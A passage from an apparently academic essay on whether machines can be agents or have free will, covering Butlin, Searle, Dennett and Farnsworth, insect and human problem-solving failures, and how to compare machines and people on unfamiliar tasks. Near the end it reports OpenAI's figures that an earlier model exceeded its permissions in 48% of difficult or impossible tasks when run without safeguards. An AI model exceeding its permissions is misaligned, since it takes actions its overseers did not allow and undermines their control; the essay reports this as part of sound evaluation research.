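R is the reward it has just received, γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. In this example, all the estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the robot corrects each estimate by half the error. On the first successful run, the error for pushing the crate is 0, so that estimate doesn't change. The error for delivering the shelf is 10, so that estimate rises to 5. On the second run, the error for pushing is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so its estimate rises to 2.25. Pushing the crate has never earned a point, but the robot now rates it above doing nothing because it leads to the delivery. After many runs, the estimates approach 9 for pushing and 10 for delivering.

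On Butlin's account, an agent learns to produce some of its outputs selectively, and that learning must be sensitive to how outputs help bring about later rewards. Two systems can therefore look very similar even though only one counts as an agent.

| System | Source of its behaviour | Agent, according to Butlin? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlexNet | Correct labels for separate images | No |
| DQN | Rewards over a whole game | Yes |
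| DQN after its learning is switched off | Rewards during earlier training | Yes |
| A network trained to copy DQN's moves | DQN's moves, supplied as correct answers | No |
| A program that plans with a ready-made model | The programmer's model, with no learning | No |
| A language model trained only to predict text | The word that actually came next | No |

The copy of DQN is the most controversial case, since it could make exactly the same moves as the original. Butlin says that the usefulness of the moves shaped DQN's own learning but affected the copy only through the choice of training data. This may seem unfair to people who learn by copying. A new employee who memorises a fire drill without ever seeing a fire surely acts when she follows it. Butlin could reply that, unlike the copy, she has spent her life learning what tends to happen to people who ignore such instructions, and follows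 the drill because of it.

Butlin also accepts that if chance assembled a perfect replica of a living adult in a swamp, the replica wouldn't be an agent at first because it would have learned nothing. Many readers will find that hard to believe of something that could already walk and talk. Still, on this account agency doesn't depend on what something is made of or who made it, which makes the account fairer than most arguments from origin. But an examiner would have to check the robot's training records as well as its behaviour.

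Butlin's 2022 verdict on language models needs updating. He was writing about models that had learned only to predict text, though he noted that developers sometimes trained them further by reinforcement learning. Such training has since become common, including on long tasks in which the model uses tools and each step changes what it sees next. A model trained in this way seems to meet his conditions, at least for the behaviour that this training shaped. But his account covers only the simplest kind of agency, so even a model that clearly met his conditions might not have free will.

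### Borrowed meaning

Some philosophers think that no amount of training can give a machine's states a meaning of their own. In 1980 John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself in a room with a rule book for handling Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and he looks up the shapes in the book and passes out other shapes, which are excellent answers. Searle argued that he would be doing just what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he wouldn't understand a word, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. A common reply is that the whole system of man, book and room understands Chinese, even if the man alone doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and still wouldn't understand Chinese.

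Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a thought or a sentence is about something. If a woman thinks "there is a dog in the yard", her thought means something to her, and she is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer's reading of 22°C is about the temperature only because people use it that way. On Searle's view, her thought has intrinsic intentionality, and the thermometer's reading has only derived intentionality.

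In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) applies this distinction to transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models. His argument, slightly simplified, has four premises.

1. Moral responsibility requires commitment-bearing agency, which means being able to stand behind one's actions and answer for them.
2. Commitment-bearing agency requires intrinsic intentionality and the capacity to regard one's actions as one's own.
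3. Such agency is a form of free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems lack intrinsic intentionality and cannot regard their actions as their own, so they lack free will in this sense.
5. Therefore, it is not appropriate to hold transformer-based systems morally responsible.

The first premise is plausible. Keshet compares someone who deliberately deceives another person with someone who causes harm during an epileptic seizure, and only the deceiver has done something to answer for. His third premise doesn't assume that free choices are undetermined, so a compatibilist could accept it too.

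The title refers to how the software picks each fragment of text partly at random, using probabilities that the network calculates. Keshet is right that such a pick isn't a choice, any more than a spin of Turing's roulette wheel is. But the software can also take the most probable fragment every time, which removes the randomness without changing the network. If a language model chooses anything, it must do so while calculating the probabilities, and we can't learn whether it does from how the software picks fragments.

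As further evidence for the fourth premise, Keshet says that the model learns statistical patterns in text without access to the things words refer to, and that sampling plays no part in training. This fairly describes learning to predict existing text, but it doesn't fit reinforcement learning, in which a model produces its own answers and is adjusted according to how well those answers score. InstructGPT, one of Butlin's examples, was already trained partly this way in 2022.

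Keshet recognises that some models also process images or sound, but he argues that text still dominates and that these models often describe things that aren't there. People misperceive things too, so such errors can't show that a system's states mean nothing to it. His argument also has less force against a warehouse robot, which continually checks its map against its camera images.

A functionalist would say that the fourth premise begs the question. Functionalists hold that a state is a belief or a desire because of what it does, such as responding to evidence and combining with other states to guide action. If a machine had states that did all of this, a functionalist would conclude that it had beliefs and that there was no further fact about whether they were intrinsic. The second premise also begs the question if "intrinsic" means something beyond what a state does. If it doesn't,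 a functionalist could accept the second premise, but would want evidence about what transformers' internal states do.

Keshet replies in an appendix that behaving the same way as a person doesn't by itself show that a system's states are meaningful to it, or that it owns its outputs as commitments. That is true, but functionalists usually care about how a system's internal states work together as well as about its outward behaviour. Keshet also says that even a complex functional organisation isn't sufficient without intrinsic meaning and authorship, but this is exactly what functionalists deny, so he gives them no reason to change their minds.

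In a more useful reply, he points out that a model may generate firm claims that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and justifications for breaking them in another, with no ability to reconcile the two. People are inconsistent too, but they can usually see the problem when a friend points it out, and some change how they behave afterwards. An examiner could check whether a given model does the same.

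Dennett challenged the distinction between intrinsic and derived meaning. He described a vending machine that accepts American quarters. Its owner ships it to Panama, where people use a coin of the same size and weight. Nothing inside the machine has changed, but the state that used to mean "quarter" now means "Panamanian coin", and a real quarter would count as a fake. The state's meaning depends on the job people give the machine. Searle could agree with this, since a vending machine is a clear case of derived meaning.

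Dennett then imagined someone who wants to sleep until 2401 and builds a robot to protect her hibernation capsule. Because she can't instruct it while she sleeps, the robot has to find energy, avoid danger, make plans and perhaps form alliances with other robots. It might develop projects she would never have approved of. On Searle's view, all its apparent plans and decisions would still have only borrowed meaning, because she built it for her own purposes.

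According to Dennett, people are in the same position as this robot. Natural selection shaped our bodies and brains in ways that helped our ancestors' genes survive, and we have since developed goals of our own that may do nothing for our genes. If the robot's meaning is borrowed from its builder, ours is borrowed from natural selection. So if borrowed meaning isn't enough for real thoughts and decisions, people don't have real thoughts or make real decisions either.

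An obvious objection is that natural selection, unlike the sleeper who wanted something from her robot, has no purposes that anybody could borrow. Dretske made a similar distinction between functions that people assign to a device and natural functions that don't depend on anyone's intentions. Dennett agreed that evolution has no foresight, but he thought we can still say what a heart or an eye is for, and that there is no deeper source of meaning than this. He accepted that there may be no fact about exactly what some of our thoughts mean, and that we may not be the final authorities on what they mean. Many philosophers find this hard to believe, because most people are quite sure they know what they mean by a word like "plus".

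Dennett's robot is instructive even for someone who doubts that part of his view. A child learns her words from other people, yet they come to mean something to her. So the origin of a machine's meanings in its makers or its training text doesn't show whether they are now its own. Dennett's robot relies on its internal states to find energy and avoid danger, whereas the vending machine only sorts coins for its owner.

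### Things that build themselves

Some biologists and philosophers think that living things have a self to which things can matter, and that present machines don't. In *Agency as Internal Control*, Babcock and McShea (2024) describe a common view that agency belongs to living systems because their parts work together in a way that gives them a special power over themselves. Babcock and McShea's own theory puts more weight on hierarchy and control.

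In *Can A Robot Have Free Will?*, Farnsworth develops an account of free will that applies directly to machines. The system must have a self, more than one option that it might really carry out, and an internal way of choosing that isn't merely random. It must predict what would happen to it under each option and compare the results with a goal that it generates internally. What he calls deep free will also requires at least two nested levels of choice and goal, so that the system has some choice about what it wants. A bacterium that swims towards sugar has only one level, because it can't adjust the settings that control its swimming. Farnsworth thinks most vertebrates probably have two or more.

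He doesn't think these calculations would be especially difficult for a computer. The obstacle for robots is that they would need a self, which he explains as organisational closure. A system has this closure when the whole makes its parts and the parts depend on the whole for their existence. A set of molecules can have a simple chemical version of it.

1. At least one molecule in the set speeds up each reaction in the system.
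2. The system's reactions make every molecule in the set from raw materials in the environment.

For example, molecule P might help make Q from surrounding raw materials while Q helps make P. The system still needs supplies from outside, as an animal needs food, but it doesn't need anyone to assemble it. A living cell does something similar on a much larger scale. A Mars rover doesn't make itself, because people gathered its materials, put it together and programmed its goals. Farnsworth therefore considers the rover an extension of us, like a very sophisticated hammer. He suggests that the rover and its human design team together would seem to meet the requirement.

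Farnsworth has reasons for this definition, which could otherwise look like a way of saying that only living things are free. We can't say that a system controls itself until we know where it ends and the outside world begins, and a casing or a skin doesn't settle that. If the rover's controlling information all comes from its engineers, a boundary drawn around the rover leaves out the source of its control. Other defenders of biological accounts add that a living thing must keep rebuilding itself to stay in existence, so some outcomes are good or bad for it whatever anybody else wants. On this view, running out of power isn't bad for the rover, though it may be bad for its engineers.

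Farnsworth also uses self-construction to answer Galen Strawson's argument that an agent can't be ultimately responsible for what it does unless it causes itself, which is impossible. An organism builds itself step by step, though not from nothing, and Farnsworth thinks this gives it a share in shaping what it becomes. But an agent's highest goal must still come from chance, natural selection or design, and he says this is true of people too, who are subject to "design" by inheritance. He thinks no agent is ultimately free, although some are free to a greater depth than others.

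That admission weakens the case against the rover. If people can be free with a highest goal they didn't choose, then the rover can't be disqualified just because engineers gave it its goal. The only remaining objection is that it doesn't make and maintain itself. A robot could meet that requirement if it gathered its own materials, built its own parts and developed its own controls from simple beginnings. Farnsworth says only that nobody has made such a robot yet.

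The link between self-construction and choosing is less clear. Two warehouse robots might have the same software and training, but technicians repair one while the other makes and fits its own spare parts. If both robots compare the same routes and change course for the same reasons, it would be strange to say that only the self-repairing one chooses its route. People with artificial hearts don't seem to choose any less freely than they did before the operation, although other people made a part that keeps them alive. A defender of the self-construction requirement could reply that the rest of the patient's body still maintains itself, and that the self-repairing robot has something at stake. But having something at stake gives an agent a reason to care how its choices turn out, and the defender would still need to show that an agent with nothing at stake can't make choices.

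A being that constructs itself can still be programmed. Ernie grew from a single cell and maintains his own body as well as anyone does, so he would have a self in Farnsworth's sense even though Diana designed him for a purpose.

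## How animals and people behave outside familiar conditions

If neither having a designer nor lacking living tissue settles whether a machine is free, an examiner has to look at what the machine does and know how animals and people cope with similarly unfamiliar conditions. The parity reply relies on the assumption that animals and people fail in such conditions too. They do, but in several different ways, and the best-known example is misleading.

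### The digger wasp and the cricket test

A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket with her sting and stores it in a burrow as food for her young. In the popular story, she drags the cricket to the entrance, leaves it there while she inspects the burrow, then comes out and pulls it in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. The experimenter can repeat this as often as he likes, and one wasp supposedly went back to check forty times. Dean Wooldridge, an engineer, told this story in a 1963 book about the brain and compared the wasp's behaviour to a computer's subroutines. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later made the story famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical.

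Keijzer traced the story to the French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who published the experiment in 1879. Fabre moved one wasp's cricket forty times without any change in her behaviour, and the other wasps he tested in that colony didn't change theirs either. But in a second colony of the same species, a wasp seized the cricket by its antennae after two or three trials and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, in a different place, he found wasps that again repeated the same behaviour every time. Fabre decided that the wasps that didn't change their behaviour were normal and the others were an exception. He gave no reason, though the decision fit his belief that God had created each species with its instincts.

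George and Elizabeth Peckham, American entomologists who admired Fabre but accepted Darwin's theory, tried the test around 1900 on a wasp that hunts grasshoppers. The first four times they moved the grasshopper on the first day, the wasp went through the whole routine. The fifth time, she took it by the head and pulled it into the nest without stopping. She did the same after four trials the next day and after seven on the last day.

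Later researchers found that the result depends on the species. Gerard Baerends found that a small caterpillar-hunting wasp repeated the visit up to twenty times before leaving it out. Walter Teschner confirmed that figure in 1959, but a related species never repeated the visit more than three or four times.

Jane Brockmann (1985) ran the most systematic test, on 31 wasps. While each wasp was in her burrow, Brockmann moved the prey to one of fifteen places two to eight centimetres from the entrance, using the places in random order. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten dragged the prey in from one of the new places, five gave up searching, and four did not finish for other reasons. When fourteen wasps took the test again, four repeated to the end and five broke out of the routine. Long repetition is common in this species, but the test does not show whether even the twelve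 most persistent wasps would have continued past fifteen times. When Brockmann then left the prey where the wasp had put it, the wasp always took it in.

The repeated visit may also be useful. Some wasps need the burrow to turn round in, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. To skip the visit, such a wasp would have to learn to turn at the entrance instead. Teschner pointed out that nobody knows whether Fabre's wasps had this problem. Another look inside may also be worthwhile because parasites are often about. Brockmann thought that the routine almost certainly guards against prey getting stuck in the tunnel, which can easily happen if a wasp pulls it in backwards. An extra visit presumably does the wasp much less harm than a blocked burrow.

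Prey also goes missing when experimenters don't interfere. Teschner watched one wasp, number 91, whose burrow was on a steep sandy slope. Six times she let go of her caterpillar to turn round, and each time it slid away before she could grab it. The seventh time, she took hold of it by the middle, dragged it above the opening, held it back with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in. Baerends used plaster nests to show that his wasps do inspect. A wasp looked after several nests at once, and a single morning visit determined how many caterpillars she brought to each, an effect that lasted into the following day.

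Keijzer also asks why scientists kept repeating the story. Wooldridge's likely source was a popular biology book by H. G. Wells, Julian Huxley and G. P. Wells, which reports the Peckhams' contrary result in the same paragraph. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, and most of his readers knew little about insects. Keijzer suggests that the story also survived because it suits opposite views of the mind. Someone who thinks human minds are not material can use it to show how different insects are from people, while a materialist can use it to suggest that people are mechanisms too.

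Keijzer's other suggestion concerns how people recognise agents. In an experiment by Barrett and Johnson, moving objects that usually looked alive stopped looking alive when viewers controlled the display themselves. The cricket test also puts the wasp under the experimenter's control, which may be why she starts to seem like a machine. Keijzer offers both explanations as hypotheses. If the one about control is right, an engineer who can make a robot repeat a mistake on demand may stop seeing it as an agent for the same reason. That reason is a poor one, because a stage magician can fool an adult in the same way several times in an evening without anyone doubting the adult's free will.

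### Insects at artificial light

Insects that circle a lamp until they drop look even more mechanical than the wasp. Fabian, Sondhi and colleagues (2024), in *Why flying insects gather at artificial light*, found evidence that a reflex for staying upright causes the circling. Most flying insects keep their backs turned to the brightest part of what they see, which for nearly the whole history of insect flight was the sky, even at night. Beside a lamp, the same reflex tilts the insect's back towards the bulb. Its wings push it roughly in the direction its back faces, so the tilt steers it round the light. They found better evidence for this than for the older explanations, that insects fly towards light to escape or mistake the lamp for the moon and try to navigate by it.

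Researchers filmed insects of ten orders around lights in Costa Rica, making 477 recordings, and tracked moths and dragonflies in a laboratory using tiny markers attached to their bodies. The insects rarely flew straight towards the light. They mostly flew at right angles to it with their backs towards it. Some climbed away from it until they stalled, while others passed over it, flipped upside down and dived into the ground.

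In the most persuasive experiment, the researchers changed only the direction of the light. The insects flew more or less normally when an ultraviolet lamp pointed up at a white sheet stretched overhead, but turned over and crashed when the light shone down onto a sheet on the ground. A simulated insect that did little more than tilt its back towards a light also reproduced the circling, stalls and dives. The results fit the moon theory less well. An insect steering by the moon should keep it on the same side of its body, but when the researchers switched from one lamp to another, 25 of the 37 insects that moved to the new lamp circled it in the opposite direction.

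Vinegar flies and three captive oleander hawkmoths flew over the lamps undisturbed, and nobody yet knows why. Fabian and colleagues studied insects only at close range, so other mechanisms may help bring insects to lamps from farther away. But in an earlier experiment they cite, only 2 of 50 moths released 85 metres from a lamp ended up at it.

The circling moth is healthy. It circles because a reflex that has kept its ancestors upright for millions of years is responding to light that no longer reliably shows which way is up, and it flies normally again when the light comes from above. Its circling is a failure of balance, so it is poor evidence about how the moth chooses, if it chooses anything. A visitor to a fairground's tilted room staggers for a similar reason, because what she sees misleads her about which way is up.

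### Practised methods that block better ones

People get stuck on problems as well as on tilted floors. Suppose someone has three jars that hold 21, 127 and 3 units of water, and must measure out 100 units. She can fill the 127-unit jar, then pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice, which leaves 100. If the jars are A, B and C in that order, the method is B − A − 2C. *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones* (Bilalić and McLeod, 2014) takes this example from experiments that the psychologist Abraham Luchins published in 1942.

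According to Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, Luchins first gave people six problems that they could solve only by this long method, then two test problems that also had a much shorter solution. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, for instance, the long method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but so does filling the first jar and pouring off 3 units. The next problem had only a short solution. An example from a later version of the task, in *Mind the Trap*, uses jars of 14, 39 and 8 units and a target of 6. The long method gives 39 − 14 − 8 − 8 = 9, which is wrong, while 14 − 8 gives 6.

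In one group of first-year college students, 77% of the answers to the first two test problems used the long method. When people reached the problem that the long method could not solve, many said it had no solution. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2010) report in *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* that a control group who saw only that problem solved it quickly. Psychologists use the German word "Einstellung" for this kind of mental set. Crooks and McNeil (2009) report in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task* that more practice can make it worse.

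Shulman objected that the long method in this task takes only a few seconds, so looking for a shorter one might well take more time than it saves. People who keep using a method that works may therefore be behaving sensibly. This objection doesn't apply to the problem where the long method fails, so that problem is better evidence of rigidity. Shulman also ran a similar experiment with ten rats. After they learned a short path to food, he used a harness to make them take a zigzag path about fifty times. When they were then free to choose, they took the zigzag path far more often than they had before the harness training.

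Expertise doesn't remove the effect. Bilalić and colleagues asked strong chess players to find the quickest win in a position that contained a well-known five-move checkmate and a less familiar one in three moves. All of them soon saw the familiar one. Only half of the International Masters found the shorter win, compared with 18% of the Masters and none of the Candidate Masters, the least skilled of these three groups. The researchers then moved one piece so that the familiar checkmate no longer worked, and every player found the shorter win. Those who had missed it the first time had the general ability to find it, but seeing an adequate solution kept them from using that ability.

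The researchers also tracked the eyes of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said they were searching for a faster win, and no doubt believed it, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the solution they already had. An examiner who discounts a language model's description of its own reasoning should remember that people's descriptions can be wrong too, although for a different reason.

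Bilalić and colleagues regard the effect as a drawback of an efficient way of thinking, because people who ignored what had worked before would have to treat every situation as new. Luchins also thought habits were useful, but he warned of cases where "the habit masters the individual". He found that a warning could help. When he told people "Don't be blind", more than half noticed the short solution, according to Futility Closet's *The Einstellung Effect* (2022).

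### Knowing a solution and failing to use it

People sometimes miss a solution even when they aren't fixed on another method. The psychologist Norman Maier (1931) hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie the ends together. PsyBlog's *Why Problem Solving Itself is a Puzzle, Even to Poincare and Picasso* (2007) reports that most people soon thought of using an extension cord or a pole, but Maier kept asking for another way until they ran out of ideas. He wanted them to tie something heavy to one cord and set it swinging. Of 61 people, 24 thought of this unaided, 23 did after he helped them, and 14 never did.

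As one of his hints, Maier brushed against a cord, as if by accident, so that it swung a little. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson later reported that fewer than a third of the people who benefited from this hint mentioned it, even after persistent questioning.

Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak studied the same difficulty in 1980 by giving people the solution in advance, as a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to the fortress are mined so that a large force would set off an explosion but a small group can pass safely. The general divides his army and sends a small group down each road, so that they all arrive together. The readers then had to work out how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays. Strong rays would kill the healthy tissue on the way, and weak ones would not harm the tumour. The answer is to aim many weak rays from different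 directions so that they meet at the tumour.

About one person in ten finds this answer without reading the story. Among students who had read it only minutes earlier, roughly three in ten found it. When the experimenters added that the story might help, the figure rose to about three-quarters. The hint did not explain how the story applied to the tumour, so most of these students could work that out for themselves but had not thought to try.

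The students' success depended heavily on whether somebody told them that the old story was relevant. This weakens the claim that people, unlike machines, naturally carry what they know into new situations. Such results don't prove that people transfer very little of what they learn, as some psychologists think, because the two problems look nothing alike and students have no special reason to expect one task in an experiment to help with the next.

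### Hurry and stress

Time pressure can make this worse. Luchins gave 98 schoolchildren the water-jar problems as a speed test, and told them that it would count towards their grades and that their teachers and principal would see the results. Some of the children cried. Only three of them (3%) solved the problem that required a new method, compared with 42% in the same experiment without the pressure.

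Stress affects some parts of the task more than others. In a 1950 experiment that Shulman describes, Robert Harris used criticism, failure and invented personality results to threaten people's self-esteem. The stressed group were no more likely than the others to use the long method when both methods worked, but they took longer to give it up when it stopped working.

John Darley and Daniel Batson (1973) studied how being in a hurry affects whether people help. They asked 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary to walk to another building and give a short talk. Some were to speak about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops for an injured man after two religious officials have passed him by. Before they set off, an experimenter told each student that he was late, just in time, or a few minutes early. On the way, each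 student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning.

Five of the eight students with time to spare offered help, as did ten of the 22 who were just in time and one of the ten who were late. The topic of the talk made no statistically reliable difference, although 53% of those with the parable helped and only 29% of the others did. With so few students, the study could easily have missed a real effect of that size, so it doesn't show that thinking about the parable had no effect. The effect of hurry is clearer, but the low rate of helping among late students comes from only ten people.

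Some of the hurried students seem not to have realised that the man in the doorway needed help until they had gone past. Others did realise, but felt torn between him and the experimenter, who was relying on them to arrive. Darley and Batson didn't conclude that the students were callous.

### Four kinds of failure

These cases differ in what goes wrong and, more usefully, in what fixes it, so it would be a mistake to group them all as "failing in an unfamiliar situation".

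| Kind of failure | Example | What helped |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rigid repetition | A wasp goes back into her burrow; a student keeps using the long water-jar method | More trials, for some wasps; a warning, for many students |
| Misfire of a sound mechanism | A moth circles a lamp | Light from overhead |
| Failure to transfer | A student doesn't apply the fortress story to the tumour | A hint |
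| Failure under pressure | A late student walks past a man who may be ill | More time |

The kinds can overlap. The chess players' rigidity was also the misfire of a sound mechanism, and hurry made the schoolchildren even more rigid.

Failures that look alike may have different causes. Fabre's wasp and Luchins's student both repeat a routine after it has stopped being useful, but the student can state her rule, and many students drop it after a three-word warning, which nobody knows how to give a wasp. A warehouse robot that keeps returning to a blocked aisle may have a different problem, such as a map it cannot update. So the baseline supports the parity reply's claim that living things fail too, but gives no reason to think that the same processes cause their failures and those of machines.

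Breaking out of a loop does not show that an animal is free, either. The Peckhams' wasp may have worked out that the visit was pointless, or she may have responded less and less to a repeated trigger, as people stop hearing a clock tick. A simple counter can also get a robot out of a loop without representing anything about the robot's goal. Wasp 91 is more impressive because her new method suited the slope, but one success on the seventh attempt could still have been luck. To decide between these explanations, a researcher would have to change how much the animal values the outcome, or how reliably the action produces it, and see whether the behaviour changed too.

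### Whether situations reduce freedom

The philosopher John Doris argued in *Lack of Character* (2002) that experiments like Darley and Batson's cast doubt on broad character traits such as compassion. If a few minutes' delay has so much effect on whether people help, someone who helps today may not be helpful in general. Doris also cites a 1972 study by Alice Isen and Paula Levin, in which a woman dropped a folder of papers in front of people leaving telephone booths. Of the 16 who had just found a dime in the coin return, 14 stopped to help her, while only one of the 25 others did.

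Doris later turned to agency itself in *Talking to Our Selves* (2015). He calls a cause of a person's behaviour a defeater if she would not accept it as a reason for what she did, were she to know about it. When a defeater is at work, he says, she isn't exercising agency. A woman who picked up the papers, for example, would hardly give the ten cents as her reason. If unnoticed causes like this are common, people can seldom be confident that they are acting as agents. Doris still thinks people exercise agency when what they do expresses their values, and that they often need other people's help to do so.

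Dana Nelkin asked in a 2005 paper what in these experiments is supposed to threaten freedom. A lack of broad character traits wouldn't be enough, because someone could be compassionate only in certain settings and still act freely in all of them. In her view, the experiments are troubling because they suggest that people are less able than they think to act for good reasons. But this is a claim about ability, and the experiments mostly measured what people did. Nine of ten late students walked past, but this doesn't show that any of the nine was unable to stop.

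Nelkin's framing is more useful than counting how many people helped, because it separates cases that the percentages combine. The late students had a reason to keep going, since somebody was waiting for them. It was probably not a good enough reason, but a person who weighs two obligations badly is still responding to reasons. Those who didn't realize that the man needed help lacked information, which is a different excuse from lacking control. The dime is harder to explain this way, because ten cents is no reason to help or refuse. It would be a serious problem for human agency if such trifles regularly decided what people did. However, when Gregory Blevins and Terrance Murphy repeated the telephone booth study in 1974, they found no such effect.

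Severe pressure may impair people's judgement more than hurry does. Doris and Dominic Murphy argued in 2007 that combat can impair soldiers' judgement so badly that those who commit atrocities often aren't responsible for them. Many people will find this hard to accept, and it doesn't follow from a study of students who were late for a talk. Still, if freedom includes the capacity to recognise reasons and act on them, exhaustion, fear and hurry can presumably all reduce it to some degree. The late seminarian may have had less control than he would have had with ten minutes to spare, and he may deserve somewhat less blame, but he still had some control over what he did.

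## How to compare machines and people on unfamiliar tasks

A person who misses a solution often finds it after a hint, a warning or a few extra minutes, and the same may be true of a machine. An examiner who compares the two therefore has to make sure that neither gets help the other lacks. *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022) says that rigorous comparisons on the same task help support accurate claims about how algorithms perform. But it is hard to give a person and a machine the same task. If a new employee and a warehouse robot both start work the morning after the racks have moved, the employee can read the signs above the aisles and has probably been told about the move, while the robot may have neither advantage.

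### The procedure

The examiner should take six steps, in this order.

1. State in what respect the task is new for each participant.
2. Match instructions, practice, time, memory and means of response.
3. Check that the task can be solved.
4. Include familiar versions as a control.
5. Score how participants fail as well as how often they succeed.
6. Repeat the test with changed surface details.

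The employee has never seen this building, but she has found her way round dozens of shops. The robot knows the building but may never have dealt with a change in it, or it may have practised on ten thousand simulated layouts, in which case one more is hardly new. An examiner often can't tell how familiar a task is to a language model. The ARC Prize Foundation, which sets puzzles for AI systems, writes some of them as grids of numbers that stand for colours. When it tested Google's Gemini 3, the prompt didn't name the puzzles or explain the colour code, yet the model used the right colours in its reasoning. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's report on its newest test, takes this as strong evidence that the model had already learned from a good deal of material about such puzzles.

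Conditions can match without being identical. A photograph of the warehouse helps the employee but is useless to a system that reads only text, so giving the system a written description may be the better match. Differences in memory are easy to overlook. The employee remembers which aisle she tried a minute ago without any help, while a language model has a record of its earlier attempts only if its harness passes one on.

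One way to find out whether a condition matters is to change it and nothing else. In *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, Laurente-Ticong describes an experiment by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra model tried to stand three bottles upright with robotic arms. Five of ten attempts succeeded. When Robocurve let the same model adjust the arms' speed and send several commands at once, all ten attempts succeeded. Ten attempts are few, but chance alone would produce a gap this large only about three times in a hundred.

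Someone should also solve the task before the examiner marks anyone down for failing it. If a locked gate blocks the only way to the packing station, participants will score zero whatever their ability. The examiner can still include impossible tasks on purpose to see whether participants notice, as long as she marks them separately.

Testing on a familiar version of a task shows whether novelty caused a failure on the unfamiliar one. In another test that Laurente-Ticong reports, nine language models took turns controlling a simulated humanoid robot in unfamiliar rooms, after five practice runs on each task. All nine earned full marks for moving through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, but none got any laundry into a washing machine. The testers found grasping a persistent problem. A robot that can't grip a shirt will fail in a familiar laundry room too, so its failure in a new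 one is poor evidence about how it handles novelty.

Success rates also don't show how participants fail. Two robots may each deliver six shelves out of ten, but in the four failed runs one drives into a rack, while the other notices that the aisle has gone, stops and asks for a new map. The examiner should record whether each participant notices the problem, stops, asks for help and recovers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will exceed its permissions. By OpenAI's own figures, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time when it ran without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. A count of solved tasks would not have shown this difference.

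The last step is to change details that shouldn't matter, such as the aisle numbers or the colour of the racks, and keep everything else the same. A participant who has understood the layout will do about as well as before. A large drop in performance would suggest that the participant was relying on the numbers or the colours.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists, following Noam Chomsky, distinguish competence, which is what a system can do, from performance, which is what it does under particular test conditions. In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf illustrate the difference with a student who passes a test by cheating, without knowing the subject, and another who knows the subject but fails because of anxiety.

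The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction between performance and competence to machines in 2020. Systems that learn from examples approach human accuracy in many areas but make strange errors that people don't. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, he asks how to tell whether these errors reflect deep differences in capacity or only superficial ones.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example from false-belief tests. In a typical test, the subject must say where a woman will look for her keys after somebody has moved them without her knowledge. A language model trained only to continue text may be unable to answer in the required format, yet it may still give the right ending of the story a higher probability than the wrong one. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) suggests that, if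 the distinction between competence and performance applies to language models at all, the probabilities are a natural place to look for competence, and the replies to prompts are performance.

Taken too far, the distinction between competence and performance could excuse any failure, since an enthusiast can always say that the machine had the competence but something got in the way. Anyone who claims a hidden competence should therefore name the obstacle and predict that removing it will raise the score. If a robot's failure is blamed on a wrong map and a low battery, but it still gets lost with a correct map and a full battery, that explanation is wrong. Similarly, a sceptic who says that a machine merely memorised the answers should predict that it will do badly when the surface details change.

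People usually get the benefit of the distinction automatically. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" for the habit of scoring nonhumans against an inflated picture of human competence. In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that researchers examine artificial systems' results sceptically but give very little attention to how they select and score the people in the comparison.

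In tests of grammar, for example, *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) notes that researchers may expect near-perfect accuracy from a neural network before they credit it with humanlike competence, while they ignore people's mistakes. Most English speakers stumble over "the rat that the cat that the dog chased bit died", but nobody concludes that they don't know English. A fair examiner would either forgive comparable mistakes in a machine or count them against people too.

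Millière and Rathkopf find a similar imbalance in research on language models. Psychologists who study people accept that someone may succeed at a task without having the ability being tested, or fail despite having it. Researchers who study language models almost always consider only the first possibility. Unless this difference has a good justification, Millière and Rathkopf say, it suggests anthropocentric bias, which they suspect comes from a reasonable wish to avoid crediting machines with human capacities on thin evidence. They are right that one bias doesn't cancel another, though the gaming problem justifies extra suspicion of anything a model could have copied from human text.

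### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper published by Apple researchers in June 2025, compared pairs of reasoning and ordinary models, such as DeepSeek's R1 and its ordinary counterpart, V3. The models had to solve four kinds of puzzle that the researchers could make harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or people who must cross a river.

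On the easiest versions, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models, or better, and wrote less. On versions of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On the hardest versions, both kinds of model scored zero. The researchers concluded that reasoning delays the collapse, but that reasoning models eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations" as ordinary ones.

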